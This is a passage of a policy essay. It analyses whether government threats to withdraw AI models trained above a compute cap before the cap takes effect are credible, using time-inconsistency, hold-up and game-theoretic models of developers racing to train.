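# Time inconsistency and the credibility of threats to roll back AI models trained before a compute cap

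## What is a rollback threat, and what would it do to an AI model?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps to slow or stop the development of AI systems that people might be unable to control. A cap applies to training done after it takes effect, so it does not cover models that some developers will already have trained with more computation than it allows. A rollback threat is an announcement that the government (or the group of states behind a treaty) will withdraw or severely restrict those models.

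A rollback threat can only work by changing what developers do before the cap takes effect. Suppose a government announces in March that from September nobody may train a model above some limit. A developer with enough chips can spend the summer training a model well above it. If the developer expects to keep the model, it will have a product that no later entrant may legally match. If it expects the government to take the model away in September, it will get only a few weeks of use, which may not justify the cost of the electricity. But withdrawing a widely used model would harm everyone who has come to depend on it, and developers know this as well as the government does.

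### Training, weights and FLOP

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Large models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Engineers set them through training, an automatic procedure that feeds the model a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model picks up general patterns from very large datasets. Post-training then changes the existing model's abilities or behaviour.

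Training an AI model produces a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model (called inference) and copy it. Many companies keep the file on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others publish it for anyone to download. These models are said to have open weights, and the company cannot recall the copies.

People usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,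 2025). The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

The proposals use computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance, and an inspector can check it. Training at the frontier also takes thousands of specialised, costly chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption.

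Training compute becomes a less reliable stand-in for a model's ability as researchers find better algorithms. Historical estimates that Scher and colleagues cite suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as able as one that took 10^26 FLOP at the start. They therefore pair their cap with restrictions on research into more efficient training.

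The better a compute cap and research restrictions hold back new models, the more valuable an exempted model from before the cap becomes. If algorithms kept improving, newcomers training within the limit would catch up with an old, oversized model in a few years. If the research restrictions succeed, nobody catches up, and the old model's owner keeps the advantage for as long as the cap lasts.

### Grandfathering and the forms of rollback

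Here, a pre-cap model means one that a developer trained with more compute than the cap allows, before the cap took effect. Broadly, a government can either exempt such a model or roll it back. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering, and new building codes commonly exempt existing houses in the same way. Rolling a model back means withdrawing it, or restricting it so much that the owner loses most of the benefit of having trained it.

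A government can roll back a model in several ways. It can order the developer to delete the weights, which destroys the model if the developer holds every copy. It can shut down the service customers use to reach the model, while leaving the weights on the company's machines. It can bar further training, so that the model keeps working but its owner may not improve it or adapt it to new tasks. Or it can limit the model's permitted uses, for example by allowing it to answer customers' questions but forbidding its owner to use it for research on new AI systems.

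These measures can be combined, and whether a given one amounts to rollback depends on where the model's value lies. Closing the service would immediately hurt a company that earns its money from subscriptions. A company that wanted the model chiefly to speed up its own research might care little about that but fear the limit on uses. A bar on further training is the least clear case. The model would age, but every competitor also faces limits under a cap, so a model that can no longer improve may still be the best on the market for years.

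A government also has to decide which models the threat covers. It could include every model above the limit, even those that have been in use for years and whose developers didn't expect a cap when they trained them. Or it could include only models trained after the announcement, which is enough if the aim is only to discourage a rush to train models before the cap takes effect.

### Existing models in the published proposals

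The MIRI draft is unusually specific about numbers, and it contains a rule for older models. The agreement would start with the United States and China and bring in other states over time. It counts any training of a model from before its entry into force as post-training, and sets a lower limit for post-training than for new models:

| Computation in one run | Pre-training a new model | Further training of an older model |
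|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

An international technical body could change these figures or grant exceptions for technologies such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but either of the two founding powers could veto its decisions.

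In the terms above, this is a fairly mild partial bar on further training. Article IV of the draft counts operations separately for each run and sets no total for successive runs on the same model, so an owner could keep making modest changes, with inspectors' approval for any run above 10^22 operations. The owner could also keep running the model and selling access to it. Scher and colleagues present the continued use of existing AI services as one of the benefits of their plan.

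They have two reasons for not restricting the use of existing models. First, by their count, between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to prevent heavy modification, which takes a large number of chips. Second, it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is putting an old one to dangerous use, and controls on use would have to be more invasive.

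The second reason depended on what models could do in August 2025. They judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). They wrote that if somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The exemption therefore reflects the capabilities of models at that time more than a principle that existing models should be left alone.

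Two further provisions could interrupt the use of an older model, though neither has that purpose. If inspectors cannot confirm that a group of AI chips is not being used for forbidden training, the operator must switch the chips off, which also stops any models running on them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also mention, as a possible extra measure, denying countries outside the agreement access to models that run inside it. A developer could lose a good deal of revenue in either case, but the loss would result from where its chips or customers were, regardless of the date or size of its training run.

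A shorter version of the training clause, *Article IV*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting superintelligence development. This version sets the same limits of 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for post-training, but has no provision on the use of existing models.

The historical precedents in the MIRI draft do not quite fit this leniency. To show that states have accepted limits below what they already possessed, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The draft agreement on AI also sets a low limit, but it does not require the parties to scrap what they have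 already built.

Under the draft, a model completed before entry into force stays in use, even if its training took a hundred times the permitted computation. A model still in training on that date would probably be treated less favorably. The draft does not discuss that case, but if a half-trained model counts as an existing AI, the rest of its training counts as post-training, and the developer may add only another 10^23 FLOP in a single run. On that reading, developers have a strong incentive to finish training before that date.

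### Where policy stands

No compute cap is in force as of early December 2026, and the United States government opposes the kind of international agreement that would create one. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

Congress may be more willing. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the edited text of a podcast episode, Rob Wiblin says the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he expects to be hard at the present level of public concern. The measures he thinks might attract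 very large majorities are more modest than a cap, such as better protection of model weights against theft or protection for whistleblowers. He also mentions "kill switches", which, depending on their design, might one day be used to withdraw a model.

The companies have moved closer to accepting limits, though not on computation. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a proposal for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to slow it down. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to caps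 on computing power. He suggests no values for the thresholds. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each successive threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a different kind of compute scheme. Companies would log what they use their chips for, so that outsiders could check how much computation goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Existing models would stay in service under such a scheme.

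A threshold based on ability would have the same gap as a compute cap, since some model may have passed it before the law took effect. Amodei's version could perhaps reach such a model, because according to Diario TI, regulators could also block a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. He also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment, which is a brief limit on permitted uses. Anthropic's wait also suggests that the judgement behind the MIRI draft's leniency is becoming harder to defend, because a leading developer now treats merely running its newest models as something that may need restraint.

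Developers will probably have plenty of notice of any cap. A law has to pass through a legislature and a treaty has to be negotiated, and Scher and colleagues recommend reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures. Training can be much quicker. At the speed per chip that they assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times their limit for new models, in about twelve days. Real runs take longer, since that speed is optimistic for so many chips and the developer also has to prepare data and test the result. Even so, a few months' warning might be enough for a company that already had the chips. If developers expect the government to exempt whatever they finish in time, announcing a cap may therefore cause the training it is meant to prevent.

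## Why would a government announce a threat it will not want to carry out?

A rollback threat has no downside for the government if developers believe it, because they then don't train the models and there is nothing to withdraw. The problem arises only if a developer trains one anyway. By then the model may be helping doctors write up their notes and programmers fix their software. The government must either withdraw a service people use or ignore its own threat, and the training the threat was meant to prevent has already happened.

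The government may sincerely intend to carry out the threat when it announces it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on military threats, Schelling observed that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds "when the chips were down". A developer can therefore believe the government is sincere and still doubt that it will follow through.

### Houses on the flood plain

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, or dynamic inconsistency. The plan that is best when a government announces it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, and other people can foresee this. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of the problem. It is mainly about how governments plan economic policy, but one of its shorter examples is very close to the case of AI models.

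Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. The government says that it will not protect any houses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost, and people know that the government will think so too. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* imagines a strict rule, "no flood relief, period", but such a rule would keep people off the plain only if they believed that the government would stand by it during a flood.

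For a compute cap, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before the cap takes effect, the government would prefer that nobody trains a model above the limit, so it threatens to withdraw any such model.
2. A developer considers what the government will want to do once the model is in use.
3. By then the training is over, and withdrawal can't undo it. Withdrawal would take the service away from its users, and if the model seems reasonably safe, the government will prefer to exempt it.
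4. The developer foresees the exemption and trains the model.

The government would have done better if it had been unable to grant exemptions.

Some simple mathematics shows where the conflict comes from. Let x be the amount of training that developers do before the cap, π the severity with which the government later treats the resulting models, and S(x, π) the benefit to society. In a simplified form of Kydland and Prescott's two-period example, a government that decides afterwards takes x as fixed and chooses π so that

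∂S/∂π = 0.

A government that could choose in advance and stick to its choice would also count the effect of π on x:

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0.

The added term is the deterrent effect. If extra training is bad for society and a harsher policy reduces it, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so the best policy in advance is harsher than the one the government will prefer later. Once the training is over, the government can no longer change x, and the term drops out of its calculation.

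A government need not be foolish or corrupt to announce a threat it will not want to carry out. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker is not short-sighted either, since it takes the whole future into account. The problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of its choices affected earlier decisions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this happens even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. Electing better people would not remove the problem. Real politics probably makes it worse. Rodrik and Zeckhauser (1988), in *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness*, note that the administration in office bears the pressure of an immediate emergency, while most of the benefit of a tough precedent goes to its successors.

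The flood plain differs from the AI case in two respects. First, Kydland and Prescott say that people build there when no law forbids it. A compute cap is the equivalent law, but it takes months to come into force, and the rollback threat has to cover that period. A government that could impose its cap overnight would hardly need the threat. Second, the government has to spend money on dams to break its word on the flood plain, whereas it can exempt an AI model by doing nothing. That probably makes the rollback threat even harder to believe.

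### A test for threats

Game theorists' test for whether a threat is believable starts with the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only its own plan. Suppose the developer plans not to train a model, and the government plans to withdraw the model if the developer does train it. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side would gain by changing its plan. If the developer trained the model, it would lose it. If the government softened its plan, nothing would change, since the developer isn't training a model anyway. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that the government would not carry out if the developer trained the model.

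In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement. A subgame is what remains of a game after the players have made some of their moves. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans remain an equilibrium in every subgame, including those nobody expects to reach. In his Nobel lecture, Selten called this the simplest refinement of Nash's concept. The University of Bonn's page on his work credits him with drastically reducing the number of equilibria by excluding non-credible threats.

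Applying the test means working backwards from the last decision. Suppose the government most wants no pre-cap model to exist but, if one does, would rather leave it in service than withdraw it. The developer most wants to train a model and keep it, but would rather not train than train and lose it. The government decides last and exempts the model. The developer knows this and trains. The only subgame-perfect outcome is therefore a model that stays in service, which is the government's second choice. If the government instead preferred withdrawing an existing model to keeping it, the same reasoning would lead the developer not to train, and the government would never have to withdraw anything.

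A rollback threat can be credible even if withdrawal would hurt the public more than the developer. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, rejects the general claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the party carrying it out. Credibility depends on whether the government, when it has to decide, would be worse off acting or not acting, so even a very painful rollback could be credible if leaving the model alone were worse.

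The test assumes that developers know the government's preferences exactly. In practice they will know less, but Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy responds to circumstances. So a developer may train if it thinks an exemption is fairly likely.

### When the government is tempted to take

Three years later, Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, studied a case with the opposite temptation. A government needs revenue and can tax either wages or capital, such as factories and machines. To encourage investment, it promises to tax capital lightly. But once people have built the factories, a heavy tax on them can't discourage their construction, while a tax on wages still discourages work. The government is then tempted to break its promise and tax capital heavily.

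*Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari 1988) works through a version of this model, illustrated here with made-up numbers. People start with 100 units of goods, which they can consume at once or store. Stored goods grow by half, so 100 units become 150. The government needs 200 units in the second period. If it can bind itself, it taxes stored goods at one third. A person who stores everything is then left with 100 units, the same as from consuming at once, and in Chari's model people save when the two are equal. The government collects 50 units from capital and the other 150 from wages.

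If the government can't bind itself, it will take all 150 stored units when the time comes, to keep the tax on wages down. People foresee this and store nothing. The government then has to raise all 200 units from wages, and everyone is worse off than if the government had been able to keep a promise.

A developer would fear a large enough levy as much as a rollback, but the two are very different for the government once the model exists. Suppose a developer spends $400 million training a model that will earn it $600 million above running costs and be worth $3 billion to its users beyond what they pay. (These figures are invented too.) A levy could take most of the $600 million for the treasury while the model kept running and users kept their $3 billion. A rollback would destroy both sums. The government would therefore have little reason not to impose the levy, so a threat to tax pre-cap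 models might deter racing where a threat to withdraw them would not. However, a levy leaves the model running and does nothing about any danger it poses.

Governments often resist the temptation to take private property. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, says that wealth always tempts governments to tax it by surprise, yet finds that they rarely do so openly. He notes that the law protects property rights, which people understand to be essential to an efficient market economy. Kydland and Prescott make a similar point about patents. Once somebody has invented a product, it would be efficient to let everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose this because it would discourage the next inventor. These protections favour the developer over a government that wants to threaten rollback, since the laws that stop a government from seizing a factory may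 also make it harder to withdraw a model.

### Hold-up in both directions

In economics, hold-up occurs when one party extracts better terms from another because the other can no longer undo an investment. Economists usually trace the idea to a 1978 article by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, and to the work of Oliver Williamson. A party can walk away from a bad offer before it invests, but afterwards it can't recover what it has spent, so it will accept any terms that are better than abandoning the investment.

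A regulator can hold up a developer by demanding more once the developer has paid for training. Rodrik and Zeckhauser describe a developing country that courts a multinational company with generous terms. Once the company has sunk its capital there, its bargaining position weakens and the government can add new requirements. Companies anticipate this, and either demand large benefits at the outset or stay away. In the invented example, the developer would not have gone ahead if the regulator had asked for more than $200 million in fees before the training run. After the run, the developer would rather pay $500 million than shut the model down, because the $400 million it spent on training is gone either way. The data centre's owner is less exposed, because it can use the chips for other work.

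The public also makes investments that it can't easily undo. A hospital may build its record-keeping around one model, and a software company may rewrite its products to use it. The government could have withdrawn the model with little disruption before these changes, but afterwards it has to consider the disruption, and the developer can use its users' dependence to bargain for an exemption. A developer that hopes for an exemption therefore has a reason to spread its model quickly, perhaps by charging less than it otherwise would.

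A compute cap strengthens the developer's bargaining position, because nobody may train a new model of the same size and so users can't wait for a rival to produce one. If several companies have similar pre-cap models, the government could withdraw one of them with fairly little harm, since its customers could move to the others. Withdrawing all of them would do much more harm, so developers that race at the same time may protect one another. Similarly, a householder on the flood plain relies on others building there, since the government would be unlikely to build a dam for a single house.

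In the example, withdrawing the model would cost the developer $600 million and the users $3 billion, so the developer and a government that cares about the users would both have reason to settle. The developer would probably pay something to keep the model running. Such a settlement is still an exemption, and a developer that expects to pay less than $200 million will train the model anyway.

### What firms gain by not preparing

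Firms can also make a government unwilling to enforce a rule by failing to prepare for it. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) examines regulations that work only if firms make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of compliance. For example, a government might announce a strict limit on factory emissions from next year. If the factories install filters, complying costs little and the government enforces the limit. If none do, enforcement might mean closing plants, so the government backs down and the firms avoid paying for filters.

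Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax may not solve the problem if it is the government's only tool. A government that would abandon a limit to keep plants open may also cut a tax for the same reason. Tradable permits can solve the problem. If the government issues a limited number of pollution permits that firms can buy and sell, there is an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government imposes the regulation.

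Permits probably work because they give firms different interests in enforcement. A factory that installs a filter needs fewer permits and can sell the spare ones to factories without filters, so it gains from enforcement, while refusing to invest becomes expensive for the others. If they all invest, nobody needs to buy permits, so the price may be low and there may be no trade. Gersbach and Glazer observe that an absence of trade can therefore be a sign of large reductions in pollution. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005) found in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* that combinations of taxes and subsidies that pay for themselves can also overcome this kind of hold-up, though the best design depends on how the firms compete. Karp (2008) found that firms facing greenhouse gas regulation imitate one another's investment decisions when they expect fixed individual limits, but make different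 decisions from one another under market-based policies.

For AI, the equivalent of a filter would be a smaller model within the cap. The owner of a pre-cap model could train one and help its customers move to it. But the owner has little reason to do this before the government decides, because rollback is more painful without a substitute. Competitors with smaller, lawful models would gain customers from a rollback, so they might press the government to enforce its threat.

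Tradable permits are harder to apply to a compute cap than to emissions. Emissions add up across factories, so cuts at one factory can offset pollution from another. A cap on each training run is meant to prevent any single very large model, and a permit to exceed the cap would allow one.

Companies appear to act on their estimate of whether a rule will survive. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) found that coal plants that were less likely to be regulated, because of a legal challenge, were also less likely to install scrubbers, which are costly systems for cleaning exhaust gases. They tended to keep their options open by buying emissions permits or switching to coal with less sulphur. Doubt about whether the government will withdraw models would instead push an AI developer towards the irreversible investment, which is training a model before the cap. A power company could wait for the courts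 and install scrubbers later, but a developer that waits to see whether the government carries out its threat may no longer be able to train the model, because the cap will have taken effect.

### Would the threat discourage useful investment?

If a government did make rollback believable, it might deter people who would have built useful models. A developer has little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on something the government may take away. Kydland and Prescott suspected that a similar fear was holding back the oil industry in 1977. Some people wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits and argued, correctly, that this could not affect past decisions. But investors who expected such taxes in the future would look for less oil. Kydland and Prescott also suggest that workers who controlled a government might choose a constitution that stopped them from expropriating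 capitalists, because the extra saving would raise wages.

A rule that covers only runs above a published cap meets much of this objection. A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it, so it knows whether the rule will apply. The rule discourages only runs that the cap will prohibit anyway once it takes effect. Limiting the rule to these runs also makes the threat more effective, since a threat deters people only if they can avoid the punishment by complying. If the government might withdraw small models too, developers would gain less by keeping theirs small.

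The reply is weaker if the limit can move. As algorithms improve, a government that wants to hold AI abilities steady has to lower its cap, and a model that was legal when trained may later exceed it. Investors in smaller models would have to trust the government not to apply the new limit to old models. This amounts to a promise not to take their property, which the government would be tempted to break in the way Fischer described.

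Extending the threat to models trained before its announcement would add no deterrence, and investors would learn that the government is willing to take what they built in good faith. But if the rule exempts those models, a developer that expects the announcement may rush to finish training before it, so the government should not reveal its plans too early.

### When the government would want to withdraw the model anyway

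A government will sometimes want to withdraw a model whether or not it threatened to. This happens when the harm it expects from leaving the model in service is greater than the loss to users from withdrawing it, for example because the model gives real help to people trying to make biological weapons. A threat to withdraw the model then passes Selten's test. A good substitute makes this more likely, because users lose less when they can switch to another model, so a smaller danger is enough to justify withdrawal.

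A government presumably imposes a cap because it believes that models above the limit are dangerous, but it may still not want to withdraw all of them. Computation is only a rough measure of ability, and a cautious government sets the cap well below the level at which it expects models to become dangerous. A model slightly above the limit could therefore be very useful and fairly harmless, and a threat to withdraw it would be hard to believe. The MIRI draft treaty spares existing models above its own limit partly because they did not seem very dangerous. The threat would be more believable against a model far above the limit. A developer might respond by aiming somewhere in between, with a model large enough to beat its lawful competitors but harmless enough for the government to spare.

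The government must also see the danger when it decides. If the harm is uncertain but withdrawing the model would disrupt users immediately, the government may keep a model it ought to withdraw.

The government also loses nothing by waiting to decide when the deterrent term in the equation above, (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ), is zero, because a threat made in advance then has no useful effect on training. The term is zero if developers would make the same decision whatever they expected to happen to the model. This is true of a company without enough chips for an oversized run, and of one that would train even if it expected to lose the model within weeks, perhaps because it could use the model for its own research in the meantime. The term is also zero if extra training does society no harm, though there would then be little reason for a cap.

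A government can threaten to withdraw a model and then exempt it without breaking its word. Fischer (1988) defines a plan as dynamically inconsistent when a later step in it stops being the best choice even though no new information has appeared. If testers find that a pre-cap model is much less capable than its size had suggested, exempting it is a reasonable response to new evidence. But if the government exempts a model because ten million people have come to rely on it, the plan was dynamically inconsistent, since both the government and the developer could have foreseen that reliance when the threat was made, and the threat had to hold for popular models in particular.

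Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can allow for real surprises by specifying different actions for different findings. A government could announce from the start that it will exempt any model that passes a particular safety test. Granting the exemption would then be part of carrying out the plan. A vague exception is much easier to abuse because, as Rodrik and Zeckhauser remark, the "national interest" provides room for many excuses. Even with a precise test, a developer that is confident of passing has as much reason to race as one that expects a general amnesty.

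An election can also change policy without any new facts about the model, because a new administration may value AI services more than the last one did and exempt a model that its predecessor would have withdrawn. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration immediately affects people's expectations, and therefore their decisions. A developer whose training run will finish around an election has good reason to consider who is likely to win.

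## How does doubt about rollback lead developers to race?

Developers race when they speed up or enlarge a training run so that it finishes before the cap takes effect. A developer that hopes for an exemption from rollback has to judge whether one is likely enough to justify the cost of training. How likely it has to be depends on what the developer would earn by keeping the model, what it would earn before losing it, and what other developers do.

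### One developer

Suppose the training run costs 3. The developer earns 10 if the government lets it keep the model. If the government rolls the model back, the developer still earns 1 because customers use the model briefly first. A developer that does not race spends and earns nothing. The unit might be hundreds of millions of dollars, but these numbers and those added below are invented.

Let p be the credibility of the threat, meaning the probability, in the developer's eyes, that the government will carry it out. On average, racing then pays

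10(1 − p) + p − 3 = 7 − 9p.

This is positive as long as p is below 7/9, or about 78%, so a 23% chance of an exemption is enough to make racing worthwhile.

A government can therefore be more likely than not to carry out its threat and still deter nobody. At p = 70%, racing gains the developer 0.7 on average, so it trains the model. If its estimate of p is right, the developer and its users will probably then lose the model. A moderately credible threat can leave the public with both the race and the disruption of a rollback.

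The same arithmetic works for other numbers. If the developer earns V by keeping the model and E if it loses it, and training costs C, rollback deters when

p > (V − C)/(V − E).

The required p falls to 44% if the cost of training doubles to 6, and rises to 89% if the value of a kept model doubles to 20. Since an effective cap makes an exempted model more valuable, the better the government enforces the cap on new models, the more believable its threat to roll back old ones must be.

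Developers will also disagree about p. One company may have good political connections and expect an exemption, while another expects its model to be rolled back. The threat has to convince the most sceptical developer that has enough chips for an oversized run, so an average estimate of 78% would not be enough.

The formula assumes that the developer cares only about its average result. A cautious company would be easier to deter, but one that has promised its investors it will lead the industry might gamble at worse odds than the formula implies.

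### Adding a rival

Now suppose there are two developers, and the government will treat them alike. If one abstains while the other races and keeps its model, the one that abstained loses L, because its customers leave for a product that it may no longer legally match. Abstaining while the rival races therefore pays −L(1 − p) on average, instead of zero. Racing is better when

7 − 9p > −L(1 − p),

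so the government now needs p to exceed (7 + L)/(9 + L). With L = 2 the required credibility is 82%, and with L = 9 it is 89%. As L grows, the figure approaches 100%.

Suppose L = 2 and p = 80%. If neither developer is racing, neither has a reason to start, because racing would lose 0.2 on average. But if one races, the other expects to lose 0.4 by staying out and only 0.2 by racing, so it races too. Both can end up racing even though both expect to lose money and would prefer that neither had started. To avoid this, each would have to be confident that the other was not training an oversized model, but a company cannot easily see what a competitor is running on its chips.

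The calculation leaves out the fact that two developers with pre-cap models would have to share the market. Each might then earn 8 instead of 10, which, with L = 2, brings the required p back down to 7/9. A rival raises the required p only if a developer would lose more by being left behind than by sharing the market. Under a compute cap it probably would, because a developer that stayed out could not catch up later by training a larger model.

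A developer that abstains may also gain if the government withdraws its rival's model, since the rival's customers will need a new supplier. If those customers are worth 2 and L is also 2, abstaining is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), and the required p falls to 9/13, or 69%, which is lower than for a developer with no rival. Competition can therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on whether developers think mainly about the customers they could lose or the ones they could gain.

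### What rollback cannot recover

So far the developer has earned only 1 before the government withdraws the model. Suppose it earns 4 instead. Racing then pays

10(1 − p) + 4p − 3 = 7 − 6p,

which is still 1 when p is 100%. The developer races even if it is certain to lose the model, because early use alone more than covers the cost of training. No amount of credibility can fix this. The most that rollback can do is take away the earnings that would have come later.

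Some of the early gains are revenue, and others come from research. A developer can have the model write software, test ideas for better algorithms or produce training data for a smaller model that the cap allows, and it keeps the results after deleting the weights. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that, with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field as with AI that has only just automated machine-learning engineering. If that assumption is roughly right, a few months with a very capable model could be worth more than the revenue from its subscriptions. The developer's engineers will also have learned how to manage a training run of that size, and the government cannot take that knowledge back.

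Delaying the rollback makes the problem worse. If the developer earns the original 1 in three months of use and keeps earning at that rate, it breaks even after nine months and has earned 4 after a year. A government might want to give hospitals and businesses a year to find a replacement, or a court might let the model keep running during an appeal. Either could be reasonable once the model exists, but a developer that foresees a year's delay has no reason to hold back.

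If a racing developer expects to lose its model on a known date, the threat may also lead it to finish early and use the model as heavily as it can before then, perhaps after less testing. The public would bear the danger of that use whether or not the rollback followed.

Early gains also affect the rival's decision. Suppose the first developer's research gives it a lead that survives rollback and leaves the second developer worse off by more than 2. The second developer loses only 2 by joining a race that will certainly end in rollback (the cost of 3 less early earnings of 1), so it will still join once the first has started. A government can try to keep the early gains small by acting quickly. If it cannot, it needs a way to make developers pay for them, which is one attraction of bonds and levies.

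### Five developers and one government

The value of p is not fixed, because the government decides after seeing how many developers have raced. Suppose five developers could race, and the government will withdraw all of the resulting models or none. Each model would cause harm of 2 if it stayed in service, so withdrawing n models averts harm of 2n. Users lose n(n + 1)/2 from the withdrawal, which is 1 for one model, 3 for two and 15 for five.

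The cost grows faster than the number of models because users run out of comparable models to move to.

| Developers that race | Harm averted by rollback | Cost to users | What the government prefers | Gain to each racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Rollback | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Rollback | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Indifferent | −2 or 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Exemption | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | Exemption | 7 |

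There are two equilibria. In the first, nobody races. A developer that raced alone would lose 2, because the government would willingly withdraw its model, so each developer stays out. In the second, all five developers race, the government exempts all five models, and each developer gains 7. A developer that dropped out would give up that 7, and the government would still exempt the other four models. Both equilibria pass Selten's test, since the government never has to do anything it would not want to do at the time.

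The outcome is stable only if none of the five developers race or all of them do. If one or two race, each would rather not have. If three or four race, a developer that stayed out would gain by joining, because four or five racers are safe from rollback. Each developer that races makes rollback less likely for the others, so a threat that would easily deter one company acting alone may fail to deter a whole industry.

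A developer can have reason to race even if it thinks each of its rivals probably won't. Suppose there are five developers, and one of them thinks that each of the other four will race independently with the same probability. If it expects the government to toss a coin over rollback when exactly three of the five race, racing is the better choice once that probability exceeds about 31%. If it knows the government will choose rollback in that case, the threshold rises to about 44%. A government would therefore do well to announce in advance that it will choose rollback in close cases.

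The developers prefer the outcome in which everyone races, at least if they ignore the danger to themselves. One company's announcement that it is building an enormous model may therefore encourage the others to race too, rather than deter them.

The race depends on users' losses from rollback rising faster than the harm as the number of models grows. If users lost 1 for each model withdrawn, however many the government withdrew, rollback would always be worth doing and nobody would race. The race also depends on how dangerous the models are. With harm of h per model, rolling back n models is worthwhile when n is less than 2h − 1, so if h were above 3 the government would withdraw even five models. Finally, the race depends on how many developers can take part. If only two had enough chips, they would be too few to protect each other.

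Suppose the government could withdraw some of the models and leave the rest, and that the harm to users depended only on how many it withdrew. With five racers, the government would then want to withdraw one or two. If it picked two at random, each racer would face a 40% chance of losing its model. That is far below 78%, so all five would still race.

A fixed order of withdrawal would work much better. The first developer on the list knows that it will lose its model however many others race, so it does not race. The next developer is then first among those that might still race, and the same reasoning applies down the rest of the list. The government would have to publish the order beforehand and resist lobbying and lawsuits from whichever company came first. The argument also fails if that company's model is so popular that the government would be unwilling to withdraw even that one model.

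### Banks that expect a rescue together

Bank rescues have a similar structure, and economists have analyzed them in far more detail. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, model banks that choose how much short-term debt to take on. More debt lets a bank invest on a larger scale, but in a crisis, a bank without cash in reserve must raise new money or cut back its projects. In the basic version of the model, a crisis hits every bank at once.

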